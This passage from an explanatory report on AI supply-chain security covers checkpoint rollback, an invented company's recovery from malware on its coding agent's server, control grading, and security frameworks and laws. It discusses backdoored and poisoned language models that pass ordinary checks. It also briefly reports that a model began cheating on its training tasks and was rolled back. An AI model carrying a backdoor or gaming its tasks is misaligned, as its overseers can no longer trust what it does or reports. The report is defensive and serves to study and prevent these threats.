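The company should return to the latest checkpoint that it signed before the intrusion began and whose training history it can still account for. A signature made during the intrusion is weak evidence because the attacker may have controlled the signing identity. The estimated start date can also change as the investigation continues. OpenAI responded to a compromise of its package service in July, but the first known file written there by agents dates from 20 April. If the start date is uncertain, the company should choose an older checkpoint.

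Laboratories also roll back models for reasons other than an attack. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had started to cheat on its tasks. Anthropic resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks, since otherwise the model could have learned the same behaviour again. Similarly, restoring a clean checkpoint after data poisoning and then training on the same records would probably bring the problem back.

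The company also has to find every copy of the checkpoint it is abandoning. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the model family behind the attack and locked its weights. Six days later it found another checkpoint from that family and shut that down too.

Whether the invented company has to train again depends on what the attacker could have changed.

| What the attacker could have changed | What the company does |
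|---|---|
| The copy on the agent's server | Reinstalls the signed 4 GB file |
| The stored 4 GB file | Repeats the compression from the signed 16 GB fine-tuned checkpoint |
| The fine-tuned checkpoint or the training machine | Fine-tunes the downloaded model again, on a clean machine |
| The fine-tuning records | Removes the affected records and fine-tunes the downloaded model again |
| The stored copy of the download | Downloads the recorded revision again, checks its digests and repeats the later steps |
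| The publisher's training data | Chooses another base model, or waits for a version trained without the poisoned data |

### Removing a backdoor without retraining

Repairing the existing weights would be cheaper than retraining, but it may not work. Further training weakened some of the backdoors that Souly, Choudhary, Hubinger and their colleagues studied but didn't reliably remove them.

Engineers could also try to remove the responsible neurons, or restore their original values from a trusted checkpoint. This might work well against an edit like Lazarus, but it is less promising against a backdoor learned from poisoned data, which may not be confined to a few neurons.

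Testing the repair is the main difficulty. If the engineers know the trigger, they can confirm that it no longer works, but the attacker may have planted a second one. Retraining avoids this uncertainty, and the hypothetical company should do it because fine-tuning takes only several hours. The publisher of a very large model might need months to retrain, so it will be more tempted to repair the model instead. Its customers should ask whether it retrained or repaired the model.

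### The invented company's recovery

Suppose that at 9:00 on a Monday, an engineer uses the fast route for urgent security fixes to install a package on the agent's server, and the release is malicious. The company finds out at 11:00 on Wednesday. By then, the malware has had all the agent's rights for 50 hours, requesting a new credential whenever the old one expired. The allow-list stopped it from contacting the attacker's server, but it could still write to tickets, which customers can read.

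| Step | What the engineers do | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Disconnect the server, keep its disk and stop all releases | The malware is still running |
| Revoke | Cancel the agent's tokens and sessions, replace every secret on the server and check for new accounts and rules | The malware has created a second key for the ticketing system |
| Search the logs | Compare the repository's own log with the agent's record | The repository received 64 branches, but the agent's record lists 61 |
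| Check the model | Compare the 4 GB file with the approved digest, which is on another system | The file matches, and they reinstall it anyway |
| Check the data | Look for records from those 50 hours in the training snapshots | There are none, because new tickets wait for a month |
| Review the agent's work | Read every change and ticket reply since Monday at 9:00 | Engineers have already merged 38 of the changes |

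The second key would have kept working after any number of password changes. The engineers had missed it because their map listed what the agent's ticketing account could read and write, but not that it could create keys. They remove that permission before putting the agent back into service.

The three extra branches came from the malware. The build system tested them, but test jobs can no longer use the release role, so the attacker gained no access to the model storage or the backups. Someone who wasn't involved in approving the 38 merged changes reviews them again, starting with those that affect logins, payments or build scripts. At 15 minutes each, this takes nine and a half hours. The engineers also check the tickets that the agent closed and the files it sent. Since the agent's key worked for all customers' tickets, the company has to tell its customers that somebody may have read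 their tickets.

The company can keep the fine-tuned model in this case. If the logs had shown that the malware arrived 45 days earlier, records from its first 15 days could already be in the latest snapshot. The company knows the source and date of each record, so it could remove those records and fine-tune the downloaded model again.

When the engineers rebuild the server, they give the agent a new identity. They keep the old account but remove all its permissions, and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

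## Judging whether an organisation has done enough

The invented company has had to warn its customers that somebody may have read their tickets. One customer, an invented bank, now wants to know whether it should stay. The company sends the bank's assessor a document saying that it signs its models, limits its agent's access and keeps backups. All of this may be true, but a company could write the same document without having done any of it, or after a check had stopped working without anyone noticing.

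A stated control becomes a verified one once somebody has run a test that would have failed if the control didn't work, and has kept the dated result. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, complain that many assessments rely on written descriptions, so two assessors can reach different conclusions about the same system. In their method, an assessor inspects a specific item for each control, such as a build log or a list of pinned packages, and scores the control from 0 to 3 under a written rubric. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a rating of how feasible each known attack technique is. This makes the calculation repeatable, but people still assign the scores and decide which controls count against which attack.

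### Evidence to ask for

The most useful evidence is a failed signature check. The assessor copies the model to a test server that matches the real one, changes one byte and starts the server. The server should refuse to load the model, log the refusal and alert somebody. The assessor then restores the byte and tries again, because a broken check that rejects every file would also pass the first test. It is also worth testing the model without its signature, and an older model that the company did sign. The older model is the harder test because its signature is genuine.

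To test backups, the assessor should ask for a restore drill. An engineer who didn't set up the backups restores a checkpoint the assessor chose to an empty machine, verifies its signature and runs the company's fixed set of prompts. Copying a 16 GB checkpoint at an assumed 100 MB a second takes less than three minutes. If the drill takes two days, most of that time went on something other than copying, such as finding the person who knows a password, and the company needs to learn this before an emergency.

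A map of the agent's permissions is useful only if it is dated. The assessor checks the date against the cloud provider's log of permission changes, and if the log shows 14 changes since then, the map is out of date. The assessor also uses the agent's own credential to try something the map rules out, such as creating a new key for the ticketing system, a test that would have exposed the company's mistake before the malware did.

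Checking a sample of accounts is likely to reveal widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single lapse. The company's 41 agents have 123 accounts. If 12 accounts have rights they shouldn't, an assessor who checks 20 at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one account does, the chance is 16%. A program should therefore compare all 123 accounts with the approved list, and the assessor can test the program by adding an unapproved right to one account.

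### The invented company's grades

The assessor uses a four-step scale, similar to Huang and colleagues' scores but designed for this case.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0: untracked | The company has no record, or no result, to show |
| 1: recorded | The company has a record, but nobody has tested whether it is right |
| 2: tested | Somebody ran a check that could have failed and kept the dated result |
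| 3: cryptographically verified | A program checks a digest or signature before every use, and the assessor has seen it refuse a bad file |

| What the assessor examines | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and parents of the base model | 0 | The model card mentions only "web text and code" |
| Behaviour of the 4 GB model | 0 | The engineers tested only the 16 GB version |
| Fine-tuning run | 1 | The training log is the only evidence |
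| The agent's permissions | 1 | The map is older than the agent's new identity |
| Restoring the fine-tuned checkpoint | 1 | The company has a plan but has never tried it |
| Files of the base model | 2 | An engineer downloaded the same revision again and got the same digests |
| Compression | 2 | A second engineer repeated it and got the same file |
| Fine-tuning snapshot | 2 | The approver's signature is valid, but nobody has seen the training program refuse an unsigned snapshot |
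| The file that the agent loads | 3 | The server refused the altered file, the unsigned file and the older model |

The 4 GB file gets the only 3 and one of the zeros. The company can prove that its agent runs on the approved file, but it approved that file without testing it. The lack of testing is the most serious finding and one of the easiest to fix, since the engineers already have tests for the 16 GB version. The other zero will probably remain, because only the publisher knows what went into the base model. Some rows can't score above 2, because no signature can prove that a model behaves well or that a restore will work.

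The bank should ignore its average grade of 1.3. If the assessor saw the training program refuse an unsigned snapshot, the average would rise to 1.4, but the agent would still be running on an untested model. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they raised a group of controls to the top score in five open-source AI projects. Their overall risk index fell by 7% for one project and 18% for another, but the worst-rated attacks stayed just as feasible because the controls against them were still missing. The falls aren't evidence that the controls work, since the researchers entered the higher scores by hand.

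### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | A requirement that bears on integrity or provenance |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Review the reputation of software before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Monitor copies of the weights across the network |
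| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Compare systems frequently with an approved configuration |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Use only software that meets SLSA Level 3 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Use only software developed in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |

The levels are about the theft of weights. RAND explicitly excludes integrity and models whose weights are already public, such as the invented company's base model. The requirements in the last column help protect integrity only as a side effect. For example, the SL3 comparison covers the system's configuration, so a company could pass it without checking a model's digest.

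An assessor can't certify a company as "SL3". RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and its experts disagreed more about the higher levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI developers at roughly SL3, but outsiders can't easily check that estimate.

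The levels are still useful for choosing a goal. SL2 assumes that no insider is hostile, which is a poor assumption for a company where any engineer might be able to alter the training records. RAND also warns that extra effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, which is another reason to ignore averages.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level. A company of 40 engineers has no use for the standard, but it might reasonably ask whether the publisher of its base model has a use for it.

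### The Coalition for Secure AI and NIST

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) gives much more prominence to integrity and provenance. It asks developers to sign checkpoints, pin software packages by digest, and keep a manifest of where the training data came from and how they processed it. It also suggests recording which calls a model's software normally makes to other programs and investigating unusual ones. This could help with an agent that suddenly opens a network connection, but it would do less against malware that writes stolen data into customer tickets, because writing to tickets is part of the agent's job.

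NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI through overlays, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and explains how to apply them to one kind of system. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, describes planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

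Assessors can't use much of this yet. In an outline for a workshop, NIST (2026) planned to publish the first draft overlay by June 2026, but the project page still listed none in October. The outline covers predictive AI, such as programs that screen job applicants, and the volume on agents is last in the planned order. NIST discusses 11 controls in detail as examples, but it only names the controls for integrity, provenance and authentic components in a list of other candidates. The outline also assumes that an organisation already has NIST's moderate set of ordinary controls in place, which a small company may not.

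The outline applies least privilege to agents as well as people, and it recommends separate identities for automated services. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes another early NIST project, which would give each agent its own identity in the company's login system instead of a shared credential.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is more developed but mainly addresses laboratories that train or test very capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices include drills, independent external auditors and a risk assessment before work starts or resumes. They define an incident as something an agent does without instructions from its operator or an attacker, so a prompt injection in a customer's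 ticket wouldn't count, although the invented company is more likely to face one.

### Which requirements an assessor can test

| Requirement | Can an assessor test it? |
|---|---|
| RAND, SL3: "Frequent integrity checks via comparison against a baseline system configuration" | Yes, by changing a setting on a test machine and waiting for the alert |
| RAND, SL4: "SLSA Level 3 specification for all software used" | Yes, package by package, but a compromised build system can still produce valid records |
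| Coalition for Secure AI: checkpoints should be "cryptographically signed and verified before use" | Yes, with an altered checkpoint |
| Coalition for Secure AI: a manifest of data sources "with precise version identifiers" | Partly; the assessor can check the sources on the list but can't prove that none are missing |
| NIST: "unique, non-shared identities" for automated services | Yes, by comparing the accounts with the services that use them |
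| NIST: "acceptable levels of trust and reliability" for training data | Not until the organisation defines them |

NIST has also published a draft method, IR 8011, for identifying which controls in its catalogue an organisation can test. A company that writes its own policy can apply the same idea by pairing each rule with a test that would show the rule had failed.

### What the law requires

All of these frameworks are voluntary. Binding duties exist too, but most of them fall on much larger companies than the invented one.

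Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An assessor can't test whether protection is "adequate" without a more detailed standard. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³, or one-fourteenth of that threshold.

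Article 15 is more specific about integrity, requiring high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and against tampering with the pre-trained parts of a model. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, but the invented company would probably face these duties if it used its model to rank job applicants in the EU.

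In the United States, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", which covers tampering as well as theft. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act introduces similar duties in January 2027.

| Measure | Binding? | Who it is for | Applies from |
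|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large developers of the most advanced models | 1 January 2027 |
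| RAND's levels, the Coalition's controls, NIST's overlays and the key practices | No | Anyone who chooses to use them | |

A voluntary pledge works only if the company chooses to keep it. In an undated critique, AI Lab Watch objects that Google DeepMind's safety framework only recommends security levels and has no way of holding the company to them. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to follow the frameworks they publish. Voluntary guidance can also acquire legal weight. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may use another nonbinding NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The invented company's most important binding duty may come from its contract with the bank. If it promises in that contract to check every model's signature, it has to do so whatever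 the AI Act says.

### Whether existing security is enough

Some specialists think that AI infrastructure mainly needs existing cloud and software security, applied properly. The incidents of 2026 support this view. LiteLLM failed to revoke a published key, Anthropic's test environment had an open internet connection, and the attacker in the November GitHub campaign used stolen tokens. None of these incidents involved changing a model's weights. RAND's experts disagreed about a lot but overwhelmingly agreed that well-built security foundations are important. NIST's outline also supports this view, because all 11 of its worked examples come from the existing catalogue and it leaves the wording of every requirement unchanged.

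Others argue that the opacity of the weights calls for new methods. Their best evidence is that a model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary check. In Microsoft's Lazarus study, one of the AI auditors passed many edited models as clean even though it had full access to the weights. Banerjee and Aarne add that the problem may get worse, citing a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour more quickly than smaller ones from a little poisoned data. They doubt that companies will pay for the necessary research and want the US government to fund it. They also propose exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI developers' infrastructure, while private security companies try to poison the most advanced models.

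Some of the other arguments for new methods are weaker. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that traditional measures alone can't meet the challenges of AI, but much of its own advice is to use signing, pinning and access control, which are all traditional. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes a NIST workshop report, which warns that conventional incident response "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. One of the participants' main worries was that attacks may move faster than people can respond, which is a real problem but unrelated to opaque weights.

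The incident record may also undercount altered models, because a stolen key leaves traces in a log, while a good backdoor may leave none. Known incidents will therefore be mostly ordinary attacks even if some models have been altered. Nobody knows how large this bias is, but it doesn't justify neglecting ordinary attacks, which are certainly happening and which a company of 40 engineers can do something about.

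Research into detecting backdoors has the strongest case for public funding. A small company can't afford such research, and a reliable detector would help everyone who downloads the same model. Funding might not produce one, given the proof that some backdoors in image classifiers are undetectable in practice. In that case, companies would have to rely on limiting what a model can reach, which they can do with existing security tools.
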